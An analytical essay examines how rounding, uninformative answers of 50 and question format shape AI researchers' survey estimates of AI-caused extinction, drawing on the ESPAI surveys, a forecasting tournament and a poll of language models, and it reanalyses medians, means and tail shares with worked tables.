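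Many respondents may have no belief precise enough for either form. They may think "possible, but very unlikely" and then look for a number that fits. On a percent scale, this could be 2 or 5. On a list that runs from a coin toss to a future president, it could be 1 in 20 million. A typed 5 then doesn't exaggerate a smaller private estimate, because the respondent never had one. We also can't treat the 5 as accurate to within a few points, as people do when they multiply it by eight billion lives.

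An example from politics suggests how this can happen. Karger recalled a New York Times podcast in which a journalist asked Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, for her probability that AI would cause human extinction. By his paraphrase, she said she had to be an optimist and would lean toward a lower risk. When the journalist asked whether that meant zero, she said no, maybe 15 percent. Karger thinks very smart people can misjudge numbers for unlikely events. But Khan may have sincerely thought 15 percent was low, since others put the risk much higher.

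Researchers can test which form gives more accurate answers about rare events whose frequency is known, such as deaths from lightning. Karger's colleague Pavel Atanasov was leading such an experiment in 2024. Early results suggested that some forms produce more accurate answers than others, but only a few hundred people had taken part, and Karger did not know whether the finding would hold. Even if one form clearly did best on these events, its answers about extinction would remain in some doubt, because respondents could be good at recalling how often things happen and bad at judging the chance of something that has never happened.

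### AI Impacts' replies

AI Impacts answered this argument in its FAQ in October 2025. It accepts that people unused to probabilities may write a small percentage when they mean a tiny fraction, especially if the question makes them think of whole numbers, but it gives four reasons to doubt that this matters much for ESPAI.

#### A tiny belief would become 0 or 1

Someone who believes the chance is 0.0001 percent and wants to type a whole number would naturally choose 0 or 1. AI Impacts finds it hard to see why this person would answer 5. It adds that many of the 0s and 1s in the data probably stand for tiny fractions of a percent, but that correcting them would not change the median and would barely lower the mean.

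That is right for anyone who has a number in mind and rounds it. If everyone who typed 0 or 1 had meant one in a million, the median would still be 5 percent, because those answers are already below it. But people can arrive at 5 without rounding. Someone who thinks "unlikely" and looks for a percentage to match may well choose 5, and Khan's 15 shows that the number can be higher still. Random misreading can also lead someone who believes the chance is tiny to answer 5.

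#### The high answers don't fit

If 5 percent means less than 1 percent, AI Impacts asks, does 10 percent mean less than 2 percent, and what would 50 percent mean? Many researchers gave answers of 10 percent or more. It would be strange if they were all trying to express a minuscule chance, and also strange if they meant their high answers but hardly anyone believed the chance was around 5 percent.

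The first half of this reply is convincing. A researcher who types 30 is very unlikely to mean one in a million, so we can't shrink every answer in the survey by the same enormous factor. The second half is weaker, because opinion can split into camps. The Institute's two groups were at 0.1 and 25 percent, and nobody's median fell in between. The Institute chose those people for their disagreement, so their answers aren't evidence that AI researchers as a whole are split this way, but they do show that thoughtful people can hold either view. Answers of 50 are also poor evidence of a real belief, since some of them mean "no idea".

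A mixture fits these points better than either extreme, with some researchers believing the risk is substantial and others using "5 percent" to mean "small". The survey cannot distinguish the two groups because both give the same answer.

#### The effect has appeared once

AI Impacts knew of only one observation of such a drop, and called it extreme and surprising. It also argued that even if the effect proved widespread, including among people with a good quantitative education, researchers would still have to show that the lower answers are more reliable than the usual ones.

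The follow-up with the shorter list showed that some people take their answer from the examples, which is a good reason not to assume that the odds form reveals what people really believe. This matters more than the reliance on a single experiment. One experiment is weak evidence for a factor of 750,000, but large effects of the response scale are not new. The magnifier scale moved the median for sextuplets by three orders of magnitude. The size of the drop for extinction and the effect of pairing odds with a list of rare events do come from only one study.

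#### More thought does not lower the numbers

If comparing extinction with other rare events permanently lowered people's estimates, AI Impacts would expect those who think about the topic a lot to have already made the comparison and to give much lower answers. In the 2023 survey, researchers who had thought a lot or a great deal about smarter-than-human machines gave numbers similar to, but somewhat higher than, those of researchers who had thought less.

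This compares different people, and some may have thought more because they were worried. Researchers who once considered the risk and found it absurd may have stopped thinking about it and so reported little thought. Those who had thought more would then give higher numbers even if thinking lowered everyone's estimate. What people think about also matters. Someone can read about AI for years without ever asking whether extinction is more or less likely than being struck by lightning.

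Researchers who had thought little or very little about the subject gave a median of 5 percent, which also makes the 5 look less like a considered estimate. The survey's example of "very little" was "I can't remember thinking about this." People who have barely considered a question but give the same answer as everyone else may be giving the number that a small but serious risk brings to mind.

The tournament is a better test of whether thinking lowers the numbers, because it followed the same people over time. The AI experts' median for extinction caused by AI by 2100 fell from 6 percent to 3 percent, and the superforecasters' fell from 0.5 to 0.38 percent. Karger warns against reading much into these changes, since other things were happening at the time, including news about AI. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that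 neither side materially moved the other in four months of discussion. The 22 people in the later project spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject, and the two groups again hardly converged.

Long and careful argument at most halved the experts' estimate, while a list of ten examples and a new answer format divided the public's by 600,000. This is good evidence against the idea that AI experts really believe the chance is tiny and would realize it after a little reflection. It is weaker evidence about how they would answer if they saw the list, because the Institute showed it only to the public.

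## Whether experts, and AI researchers, answer in the same way

Most evidence on rounding, uninformative answers of 50% and overestimated small probabilities comes from studies of the general public, such as older Americans, Dutch panel members, German households and students. AI researchers are better educated and more used to numbers than most of these people, so they should round less coarsely. They also know far more about AI systems.

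But knowing how to train an AI system is different from knowing how likely such systems are to cause a catastrophe, which also depends on governments, companies and luck. Grace and colleagues warn that their respondents, though experts in AI research, may lack general forecasting skill.

### Experts in other fields

Professional economic forecasters round too, though their round numbers seem to mean something else. Dovern and Glas note that forecasters who use more round probabilities tend to report narrower spreads, the reverse of the pattern among German households. Perhaps some professionals use a statistical model, which produces numbers like 7 or 23 for every range of inflation, while others judge by feel and put a few round numbers on the ranges they think most likely. The second group would then report less uncertainty without being any better informed. If so, an expert's round number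 is not an admission of uncertainty. Nobody has a tested statistical model of AI catastrophe, so AI researchers mostly have to judge by feel.

A survey about pandemic influenza is closer to the AI case, because it concerned a disaster that had not happened. In October 2005, when many people feared that H5N1 bird flu would start a pandemic, the epidemiologist Larry Brilliant called a meeting of public health and technology experts. Beforehand, Bruine de Bruin, Fischhoff and colleagues asked them how likely the virus was to start spreading efficiently between people within three years. According to *Communicating Uncertainty*, in Issues in Science and Technology, the health experts generally answered around 10 percent, though a minority gave higher numbers. The technology experts' answers were higher.

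The article suggests that the technology experts saw how worried the health experts were and assumed the probability was high. But the health experts could be very worried about a 10 percent probability, because the expected death rate among the infected was 15 percent. AI researchers could resemble either group. They know the technology as the health experts knew the virus, but many have never studied the danger and may know mainly that some prominent colleagues are alarmed.

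H5N1 didn't cause a pandemic, but judging whether 10 percent was a good answer takes a long record of forecasts, in which events given a 10 percent chance should happen one time in ten. The same article compares weather forecasters with foreign policy experts on this test. Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler found that it rains about 70 percent of the time when weather forecasters give a 70 percent chance. Philip Tetlock, who collected forecasts from foreign policy experts for many years, found the experts generally overconfident. Weather forecasters soon learn whether it rained, but AI researchers get no such feedback about catastrophe, so the foreign policy experts are probably the better comparison.

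### What rounding costs a forecaster

Describing probabilities in words has its own problems, although people who prefer words often argue that experts' numbers are vague anyway, so rounding them should do little harm. In 1951, a US intelligence estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". The intelligence analyst Sherman Kent later asked the other members of the board that had agreed on this wording what odds they had meant. Their answers ran from 1:4 to 4:1, or 20 to 80 percent, according to Issues in Science and Technology.

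Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2017), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, tested the argument by rounding 888,328 forecasts from a geopolitical forecasting tournament to match common verbal expressions of probability, including those recommended to intelligence analysts. The rounded forecasts were consistently less accurate. Barbara Mellers, one of the researchers, told the U.S. Holocaust Memorial Museum that coarse scales discard the beliefs of the most accurate and thoughtful forecasters. Friedman added that the gains from precision were especially large for very rare events.

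A little arithmetic shows why rare events suffer most. A common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast, written as a fraction, and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If the true chance is *p* and the forecaster reports *r*, then

expected score = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*r* − *p*)²

No forecaster can avoid the first term. The second is the penalty for reporting something other than *p*. Suppose a scale has seven equal steps, and we replace each forecast with the midpoint of its step.

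| True chance and original forecast (percent) | Forecast after coarsening (percent) | Unavoidable score | Added by coarsening | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7.1 | 0.0010 | 0.0050 | 497% |
| 1 | 7.1 | 0.0099 | 0.0038 | 38% |
| 10 | 7.1 | 0.0900 | 0.0008 | 1% |
| 45 | 50 | 0.2475 | 0.0025 | 1% |

Someone who can tell a one in a thousand chance from a one in a hundred chance cannot express the difference on such a scale, while someone whose forecasts are all near the middle is hardly affected.

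This doesn't prove that AI researchers lose much information by answering 5 percent. Friedman and colleagues rounded the answers afterwards and could check them against what happened. Accuracy fell because the original numbers contained real information about those events. A researcher who answers 5 percent for AI catastrophe may be rounding a considered estimate of 2 percent, or may have had nothing more precise to give.

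### How AI researchers use the percent scale

ESPAI's questions about timing show how researchers answer on less dramatic subjects. Adamczewski (2024) published summaries of the raw 2023 answers, and his code, in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*. Some respondents gave the chance that, within a given number of years, machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others gave the chance that machines would be able to take over every occupation. The table gives the answers, in percent, at three points in the ranking from lowest to highest.

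| Question | 15th percentile | Median | 85th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks, 10 years | 0 | 10 | 50 |
| All tasks, 20 years | 4 | 30 | 75 |
| All tasks, 40 years | 10 | 50 | 95 |
| All occupations, 10 years | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| All occupations, 20 years | 0 | 2 | 30 |
| All occupations, 50 years | 0 | 10 | 60 |

Thirteen of these values are above zero, and eleven of those are multiples of 5. If researchers reported to the nearest percentage point and their beliefs were spread evenly, we would expect only two or three to be multiples of 5. The exceptions are 2 and 4, which fits Giustinelli and colleagues' finding that older Americans tended to round more finely near the ends of the scale.

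AI researchers also often choose the ends of the scale. At least half gave a 0 percent chance that all occupations would be automated within ten years, and more than a quarter gave a 100 percent chance that retail sales jobs would be automated by 2073. When Grace and colleagues asked how much less progress AI would have made with half as much computing power, research effort or other inputs, many more people than they expected answered 0 or 100 percent. They suspect that some had misunderstood the question.

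Some ESPAI medians have barely moved. In the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys, researchers estimated how likely explosive technological progress would be after machines reach human level. The median was 20 percent within two years and 80 percent within thirty years in all three surveys. Grace and colleagues call these results remarkably stable. Opinion may have been stable, but when many people give the same round number, the median can stay there even if opinion shifts a little.

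Numerical training does not prevent plain mistakes either. In 2023, 196 respondents, about 7 percent, gave lower probabilities for later dates, although an event cannot be less likely to have happened by 2043 than by 2033. Seven of them gave answers that added up to 100 percent, probably because they treated the three dates as alternatives and divided the total among them.

The most striking result in the table is that the median chance within twenty years was 30 percent for all tasks but 2 percent for all occupations. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation.

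Grace and colleagues do not know why numerate experts gave answers more than a factor of ten apart to two questions that should have received similar answers. They mention that the occupations question followed questions about particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, and that thinking through these examples may have changed people's expectations. This would resemble the effect of the Forecasting Research Institute's list of rare events, though it is much smaller. Respondents may also have thought that automating occupations requires companies to adopt the machines, despite an instruction to consider only what was feasible.

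### Their answers on extinction

Neither Grace and colleagues nor Kauk reports how many researchers answered exactly 0, 1, 5, 10, 20 or 50 on the extinction questions, or how many gave a number that isn't round. The individual answers are public, so anyone could count them. Even without the counts, the published summaries narrow down where the answers must lie.

They are most informative for the five-outcome question, which 2,704 people answered in 2023. Grace and colleagues report that 57.8 percent of respondents gave "extremely bad" outcomes at least a 5 percent chance, about 38 percent gave them at least 10 percent, and one in ten at least 25 percent. Subtracting these shares from one another gives the following distribution.

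| Answer for "extremely bad" | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Less than 5 percent | 42 percent |
| At least 5 but less than 10 percent | 20 percent |
| At least 10 but less than 25 percent | 28 percent |
| 25 percent or more | 10 percent |

Between 8 and 20 percent of respondents answered exactly 5. At least half answered 5 or less, because the median was 5, and 42 percent answered less than 5, which gives the lower limit. The upper limit is the share who answered from 5 up to 10. The true figure is probably close to 20 percent, since few people write 6, 7, 8 or 9.

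The share of respondents who answered 0 is harder to determine. According to the same paper, 64 percent gave some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes, so at most 36 percent answered 0 for the bad ones. At least 6 percent must have answered between 0 and 5. Respondents could not skip this question and continue with the survey, so even researchers with no view had to give five numbers.

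For the three versions of the direct question, the paper gives the distance between the lower and upper quartiles, which bound the middle half of the answers. It does not give the quartiles themselves, but we can infer them.

| Version (2023) | Answers | Mean (percent) | Distance between quartiles (points) | Probable quartiles (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 1,321 | 16.2 | 19 | 1 and 20 |
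| Loss of control | 661 | 19.4 | 29 | 1 and 30 |
| Within 100 years | 655 | 14.4 | 19.9 | 0.1 and 20 |

On the general version, the lower quartile cannot be above the median of 5, so the upper quartile must lie between 19 and 24. The only multiple of 5 in that range is 20, which puts the lower quartile at 1. By the same reasoning, the quartiles for loss of control could be 1 and 30 or 6 and 35, but hardly anyone answers 6. In 2022, when only about 150 people answered each version, the distances between the quartiles were also 19 and 29. The spread of a small sample would normally change a little from year to year, unless the quartiles fall on numbers that many people choose.

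The distance of 19.9 between the quartiles on the hundred-year version is not a whole number, so some researchers must have typed decimals. If the upper quartile was 20, about a quarter of respondents answered 0.1 percent or less. This weakens the argument that a typical answer of 5 is a clumsy attempt to write a tiny number, because some AI researchers who think the chance is tiny do write tiny numbers. It is weaker evidence of how many do so, since the lowest quarter also includes everyone who typed 0.

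The lower quartile was about ten times smaller on the hundred-year version of the question than on the general one, but this may not reflect a large difference in opinion. If 24 percent of those asked the general version and 26 percent of those asked the hundred-year version answered 0.1 percent or less, the lower quartiles could be 1 percent and 0.1 percent.

Kauk found that the middle 90 percent of answers to the general version ran from 0 to 70 percent, so at least one researcher in twenty answered 0 or a fraction too small to show. The lower quartile was 1 percent, so no more than one in four did.

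The same figures imply that at most a fifth of respondents answered exactly 50, because at most a quarter answered more than 20 and about one in twenty answered 70 or more. In the HRS, a larger share of older Americans answered 50 to questions about inflation and economic depression. A fifth would still be a lot for an event that the median respondent considers unlikely, but the true share could be anywhere below that.

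The highest answers depend on the question. The mean was 9 percent for "extremely bad" outcomes on the five-outcome question and 16.2 percent on the general version of the direct question, although the median was 5 percent on both. Some of this gap could come from people with no idea, who would write 20 on the first question and 50 on the second. To explain all of it, about 24 percent of respondents would have to have answered this way, but no more than a fifth can have typed 50. The rest may come from the direct question's mention of disempowerment, or from the requirement that the five answers add up to 100.

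AI Impacts also changed a few answers when it prepared the data. It removed most non-numerical answers but converted those with an obvious meaning to numbers, so "<20" became 20. By the same rule, an answer of "<1", meant as a tiny chance, would become 1. Such cases are probably rare, but they would affect the answers that are hardest to interpret.

### Much smaller numbers in the tournament

XPT participants gave far smaller probabilities than most ESPAI respondents, especially for the near future. Tournament participants estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by each of three dates. These are the median answers in percent.

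| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.0001 | 0.03 | 0.38 |
| AI experts | 0.02 | 1.1 | 3 |
| General public | 0.001 | 1 | 2 |

Even members of the public, who gave 2 percent for 2100, gave one in 100,000 for 2030. So people can type small decimals when a question gives them a reason to. Here the reason may have been the dates, since someone who gives 2 percent by the end of the century needs a much smaller number for the next few years. ESPAI gives each respondent only one version of the direct question, so nothing prompts that comparison.

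The medians don't show how widely forecasters disagreed. The Forecasting Research Institute has released the individual answers, and among the 88 superforecasters the highest estimate for 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest, not counting answers of exactly 0. More than half of these forecasts would have been 0% if rounded to whole percentages. The answers of 0% and 1% in ESPAI could conceal a similar range of views.

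The 29 AI experts in the tournament were closer to the ESPAI respondents. Apart from two much lower answers, their estimates for 2100 were spread fairly evenly from about one in a thousand to near certainty. Their median of 3 percent was not far from the 5 percent on ESPAI's broader hundred-year version. The tournament's experts had far more time and plenty of background material, so haste alone probably doesn't explain the ESPAI respondents' numbers. But that material included earlier expert estimates where these existed, which may have given the tournament's experts a starting point.

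For 2030, by contrast, the AI experts agreed that the chance was small, but their answers ranged over about ten orders of magnitude.

### Whether more thought changes the answer

If "5 percent" were only a number that comes to mind, people who had thought about the subject should give different answers from people who hadn't. On ESPAI's direct question, the median was 9 percent among researchers who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, and 5 percent among those who had thought little. The 9 is unusual because nearly all the other medians are round. Almost half of the first group answered 10 or more, so a few more answers that high would have moved its median to 10.

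On the five-outcome question, both groups had a median of 5 for "extremely bad". The median was also 5 in every other group compared, whether respondents worked in industry or academia, and whether they had studied in Asia, North America or elsewhere. Medians for the better outcomes varied between groups, with "extremely good", for example, ranging from 10 to 15. The constant median of 5 suggests that a large share of respondents in every group gave that answer.

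Grace and colleagues also report a much larger difference, but it is probably a mistake. A table in their January 2024 paper gives the share of each group who thought an extreme outcome had more than a 10 percent chance.

| Outcome | Had thought little (621 people) | Had thought a lot (1,113 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 68 percent | 41 percent |
| Extremely bad | 34 percent | 71 percent |

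According to this table, 71 percent of those who had thought a lot gave "extremely bad" more than 10 percent, but their median for that outcome was 5. Both figures can't be right. The table also shows 41 percent of them giving "extremely good" more than 10 percent, which doesn't fit their median of 15 for that outcome. Swapping the two numbers in the right-hand column removes both contradictions.

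The total for the whole survey supports the swap. About 38 percent of all respondents gave "extremely bad" at least 10 percent. With the figures as printed, only about 3 percent of the people who had thought a moderate amount could have done so, far fewer than in either of the other groups. After the swap, the figure for them is about 37 percent, between the 34 percent of those who had thought little and the 41 percent of those who had thought a lot. (The table says "greater than 10%", but its figures seem to include people who answered exactly 10, since those who had thought little had a median of 10 for "extremely good".)

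With the corrected figures, researchers who had thought more were somewhat more likely to give high answers for both extreme outcomes. The gap between 34 and 41 percent still fits AI Impacts' argument that more thought does not lower the numbers, but supports it much less than a gap between 34 and 71 percent would.

The survey at Harvard in March 2026 covered the same people before and after a public event at which Nate Soares, who argues that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone, spoke with a moderator who raised objections. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the 89 people who answered both times gave similar estimates before the event, regardless of how much they already knew about the subject.

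Afterwards, those who had known a little moved up by 12 points on average, while the ten self-described experts moved down by 4. Eight of the experts chose the same range as before, and none chose a higher one. Ten experts are too few to show a trend, and the form's ranges, up to 20 points wide, could hide smaller changes. The result for newcomers is clearer, since nine of the 15 raised their estimate after about an hour and none lowered it. People who have hardly considered the question change their estimates easily, and ESPAI has hundreds of such respondents.

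### The same question put to language models

In November 2026, Kauk questioned 241 AI language models from 33 developers. Kauk repeated the general version of ESPAI's question word for word and asked for a probability between 0 and 1, using as many decimal places as needed. Kauk also asked for a range that the model was 90 percent confident contained the true value, the most likely cause and a short explanation. Kauk ran each query five times and averaged the answers.

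The median across the models was 10.0 percent and the mean was 10.2 percent. The middle 90 percent of models fell between 3.5 and 15.8 percent, compared with 0 to 70 percent for the researchers, whose answers varied five times as much. At most about one model in twenty averaged above 15.8 percent, so replies of 50 percent, which might mean "no idea," must have been rare. Almost no models gave the very small probabilities common among superforecasters.

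Rounding is harder to see, because the published figures are averages. Four replies of 10 percent and one of 5 percent average 9 percent, which looks precise although each reply was round. The raw replies are public and could show how much rounding there was. Kauk's prompt invited decimals and ESPAI does not, so a difference in rounding between models and researchers might come from the way the question was asked.

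The models' agreement is weak evidence about the risk, since their answers probably reflect published polls of experts. Kauk found words such as "survey", "experts" or "researchers" in 18 percent of the explanations. He considers it plausible that the 10 percent figure reflects an average of what people have written, adjusted by the training that shapes how models respond. That figure also lies between the median of 5 percent and the mean of 16.2 percent that AI Impacts published for the same question in 2023, roughly where a blend of the two would fall. Because the models were trained on overlapping text, the 241 models' answers are not independent. Newer models agreed more closely than older ones, and Kauk says this may be because they share more training data or similar training methods.

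Two of his results are harder to explain as averaging. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates, from 7.0 percent for a typical model at the cheapest end to 13.2 percent at the most expensive. Models that reasoned for longer gave nearly the same estimate but a higher upper limit, which was 2.7 points higher at the maximum setting than at medium. Kauk cautions that price is an imperfect measure of capability and that these are only associations.

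The study shows what someone is likely to read after asking a chatbot. It does not show what a researcher means by "5 percent", because the models' replies are not beliefs that a person has rounded. Kauk sees a risk that AI systems will convey a consensus that humans do not have. Chatbot answers could also affect future surveys, because a researcher with no view of their own who consults a language model before answering will probably see a number near 10 and may enter it.

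## How far these patterns move medians, means and tail shares

Rounding, "no idea" answers of 50 and inflated small answers distort the median, the mean and the tail share by different amounts. An invented sample shows how large each effect can be, because we can change a few answers and recalculate. Suppose 100 researchers answer the general question about AI catastrophe like this:

| Answer (percent) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 | 30 | 50 | 75 |
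|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 10 | 14 | 6 | 18 | 16 | 3 | 11 | 3 | 5 | 9 | 5 |

The median is 10 percent, the mean is 15.9 percent, and 52 percent of the group answer at least 10 percent. The counts are made up, but the mean is close to the 16.2 percent that AI researchers gave in 2023. The 14 people who answered 50 or 75 percent contribute 825 of the 1,591 points in the sum of all answers, more than half.

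### The median

With 100 answers in order, the median is halfway between the 50th and the 51st. Here 48 people answered 5 or less and the next 16 answered 10, so both middle answers are 10. If three of those 16 had answered 5 instead, 51 people would have answered 5 or less, and the median would be 5. A newspaper could then report that researchers' estimate of the risk had halved, although the mean would have fallen by only 0.15 percentage points.

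Those three people need not have changed their minds. Someone who believes the chance is 7 or 8 percent and wants to give a round number has to choose between 5 and 10, and might choose differently on another day. The median also depends on who happens to be sampled. If we picked another 100 people at random from the same population, their median would be below 10 almost four times in ten.

Statisticians have an old remedy for data that come in classes, such as incomes in brackets. They spread the people in each class evenly over its width and find the point with half the group on either side. This is the *grouped-data median*:

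grouped-data median = L + w × (N/2 − F) / f

N is the number of people, L is the lower end of the interval that contains the middle person, w is that interval's width, f is the number of people in it and F is the number of people below it.

For the sample, we read 5 as anything from 2.5 to 7.5 and 10 as anything from 7.5 to 12.5. The middle person is in the upper interval, so L is 7.5, w is 5, F is 48 and f is 16. The result is 7.5 + 5 × 2/16, or about 8.1 percent. After three people switch from 10 to 5, the middle person is in the lower interval, which has 30 people below it and 21 in it. The result is then 2.5 + 5 × 20/21, or about 7.3 percent.

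| People who type 5 instead of 10 | Ordinary median | Grouped-data median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 8.1 | 15.9 |
| 1 | 10 | 7.8 | 15.9 |
| 2 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 15.8 |
| 3 | 5 | 7.3 | 15.8 |
| 4 | 5 | 7.0 | 15.7 |

The grouped-data median falls by about a quarter of a point for each person who switches, while the ordinary median drops from 10 to 5 as two people switch and otherwise stays the same.

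The grouped-data median depends on the intervals we choose. If everyone who answered 10 was rounding to the nearest 10, their beliefs could be anywhere from 5 to 15, and some would overlap with the beliefs of people who answered 5. The median would then be 7.1, and 6.7 after the three switches. So we can't know the median to within a point, but three switches lower it by less than one point with either set of intervals.

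The grouped-data median also assumes that people's beliefs are spread over the interval. Some researchers may believe exactly 5 or 10, for example because they adopted the figure from an earlier survey. If they all did, nobody would hold a belief near 8.1, and the ordinary median would describe the group's beliefs correctly. The grouped-data median would still be better for comparing two years, because it changes in proportion to the number of people who moved from one answer to another.

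### The mean

Rounding has little effect on the mean, because people who round up mostly offset people who round down. If everyone rounded as far as possible in the same direction, the mean belief would lie between 14.1 and 17.8 percent, assuming that multiples of 5 represent intervals five points wide and smaller answers are accurate to the nearest whole percent.

Such an extreme case is unlikely. Slightly more people may round up than down because higher estimates are rarer, so an answer of 10 probably covers more 8s than 12s. If the average belief behind each multiple of 5 were half a point below the answer, the mean would fall only slightly, from 15.9 to 15.6.

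### Tail shares

In the sample, 52 percent of people gave an answer of at least 10 percent, but only 36 percent gave an answer above 10 percent. The difference is the 16 people who typed exactly 10, and we can't tell whether they believe 9 or 11. If we read 10 as 7.5 to 12.5, the share who believe the chance is at least 10 percent is between 36 and 52 percent. Spreading the 16 people evenly over that interval would give 44 percent.

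The range becomes wider if the people who answered 50 had no idea, since their belief could then be on either side of any threshold. Nine people answered 50, so the lowest possible share falls from 36 to 27 percent. The highest stays at 52, because these nine already count as being above 10. The same calculation for other thresholds gives these results, all in percent of the group:

| Threshold | Answered at or above it | Answered above it | Possible share if the 50s are also unknown |
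|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 70 | 52 | 43 to 70 |
| 10 | 52 | 36 | 27 to 52 |
| 20 | 33 | 22 | 13 to 33 |
| 25 | 22 | 19 | 10 to 22 |
| 50 | 14 | 5 | 5 to 14 |

Rounding affects tail shares most at the usual thresholds, because those are the numbers people round to. A threshold halfway between two common answers avoids the problem. If people who answered 10 percent were rounding to the nearest 5, then 52 percent of the group believe the chance is above 7.5 percent, and 36 percent believe it is above 12.5 percent. These shares are odd to quote in a headline, but they do not depend on which way anyone rounded. If some people round to the nearest 10, a few answers remain in doubt even at these thresholds.

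Rounding matters much less at a threshold of 25 percent than at 10 percent, because only three people in the sample answered exactly 25 percent. The main uncertainty there is how many of the 50 percent answers are real estimates.

### The 50s

The simplest treatment is to drop everyone who answered 50. That leaves 91 people, 48 of whom answered 5 or less, so the median falls to 5. The mean falls to 12.5, and the share who answered at least 10 falls to 47 percent.

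Redistribution, which Bruine de Bruin and her colleagues proposed, moves only the excess 50s to other values. If two 50s would fit the shape of the other answers, the remaining seven are excess, and the result depends on where the analyst puts them.

| Treatment of the nine 50s | Median | Mean | Share answering at least 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep them all | 10 | 15.9 | 52 |
| Drop them all | 5 | 12.5 | 47 |
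| Keep two, move seven in proportion to the other answers | 5 | 13.3 | 48 |
| Keep two, spread seven evenly from 0 to 100 | 10 | 15.9 | 51 |
| Replace them all with 0 | 5 | 11.4 | 43 |
| Replace them all with 100 | 10 | 20.4 | 52 |

Dropping the nine 50s gives exactly the same median, mean and tail share as redistributing them in proportion to the other 91 answers, because those answers keep the same relative weights. Both methods therefore assume that people with no idea would have answered like everyone else if pressed. Spreading the excess 50s evenly hardly changes any of the three figures.

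If we assume nothing about these nine people, the mean could be anywhere from 11.4 to 20.4 (last two rows), a wider range than the worst case for rounding. The grouped-data median again moves less, falling from 8.1 to 6.8 if we drop all nine and to 7.9 if we spread them evenly.

Some people who give a number in the middle of the scale mean it. Palisade Research, a nonprofit, published interviews in 2026 with twelve current and former employees of leading AI companies. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about half and compared it to a coin toss, according to SMARTmania's Czech news article *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Dropping every answer of 50% would remove considered views like his along with the guesses.

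Another interviewee, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, put the chance at at least 10 percent, which he called absurdly high. If a survey asked him for one number, he might well type 10, and an analyst who read that as a range of 7.5 to 12.5 would place half the range below his stated minimum. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts, and many work on safety, so the interviews don't show how common either view is among AI researchers.

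### How close the ESPAI medians were to changing

The same steps work on the real survey, as far as the published figures allow. The most useful figures are the shares of people who answered at least 10 percent, since a median of 10 requires at least half the answers to be 10 or higher. Grace and colleagues report that in the 2023 survey, 47 percent of people gave such an answer to the general version of the direct question, 51 percent to the version about loss of control and 41 percent to the version about the next 100 years.

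Their paper describes these shares as "at least" 10 percent in the abstract and as "greater than" 10 percent next to the results. "At least" must be correct, so the shares include people who answered 10. If 51 percent of people had given more than 10 percent for loss of control, the median would have been above 10, but it was exactly 10.

We can use each share and the number of answers to estimate how many people would have had to type 10 instead of 5, or the reverse, to change the median. The counts are approximate because the published shares are rounded.

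| Round and question | Answers | Share answering at least 10 | Median | Switches needed to change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, five outcomes | 559 | 48 | 5 | about 12 |
| 2023, five outcomes | 2,704 | 38 | 5 | about 330 |
| 2023, general | 1,321 | 47 | 5 | about 40 |
| 2023, loss of control | 661 | 51 | 10 | about 10 |
| 2023, within 100 years | 655 | 41 | 5 | about 60 |
| 2024, three versions pooled | 1,489 | 51 | 10 | about 15 |

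SMARTmania gives a pooled 2024 median of 10 percent for 1,489 people. This fits the pooled shares in Portfolio, which reports that 51 percent of answers were 10 percent or higher and 26 percent were 25 percent or higher. Those shares place the median between 10 and 25 percent.

Only the 2023 median for the five-outcome question was far from changing. On the loss-of-control question, different answers from ten of the 661 respondents could have moved the median from 10 percent to 5 percent. When reports quote "5 percent" for one question and "10 percent" for another, the difference mostly reflects whether at least half of respondents answered 5 percent or less.

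#### Loss of control against AI in general

In 2023, the question about loss of control had a higher median answer than the general question, although loss of control is the narrower event. The tail shares differed much less, with 47 percent of respondents giving a probability of at least 10 percent on the general question and 51 percent on the loss-of-control question. Two random groups of this size would often differ by two or three points even if they held identical views, so the four-point gap could be chance.

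The means also differed, at 16.2 percent for the general wording and 19.4 percent for the loss-of-control wording, according to AI Impacts. Assuming that answers to both versions varied about as much as those to the general version, the 3.2-point gap is nearly three times the standard error, the typical size of a difference that chance alone would produce. Rounding can't explain this gap because it has little effect on a mean. Clustering on round numbers made a small inconsistency look like a doubling, but people who received the loss-of-control wording probably did give somewhat higher numbers.

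#### Experience in the field

AI Impacts also reports that 57.8 percent of respondents to the five-outcome question gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 percent chance. The share was 51.4 percent among those with at least ten years in their current field and 48.0 percent among those with at least twenty. The median was therefore at least 5 percent overall and in the ten-year group, but below 5 percent in the twenty-year group.

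Few people answer 4 percent, so the most experienced group's median could easily be 3 or 2 percent. A headline could then say that veterans see half the risk that other researchers do, even though the share giving 5 percent or more differs by only 3.4 points between the ten-year and twenty-year groups, and the first group includes everyone in the second. The shares show, without any such jump, that people with longer experience are somewhat less likely to give 5 percent or more.

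#### The 50s in the real data

At most about a fifth of researchers answered exactly 50 percent on the general question in 2023. For any share up to that limit, we can calculate how dropping those answers would change the mean, which was 16.2 percent, and the share of researchers who answered at least 10 percent, which was 47 percent.

| Share who answered exactly 50 | Mean without them | Share answering at least 10 without them |
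|---|---|---|
| 0 percent | 16.2 | 47 |
| 5 percent | 14.4 | 44 |
| 10 percent | 12.4 | 41 |
| 20 percent | 7.8 | 34 |

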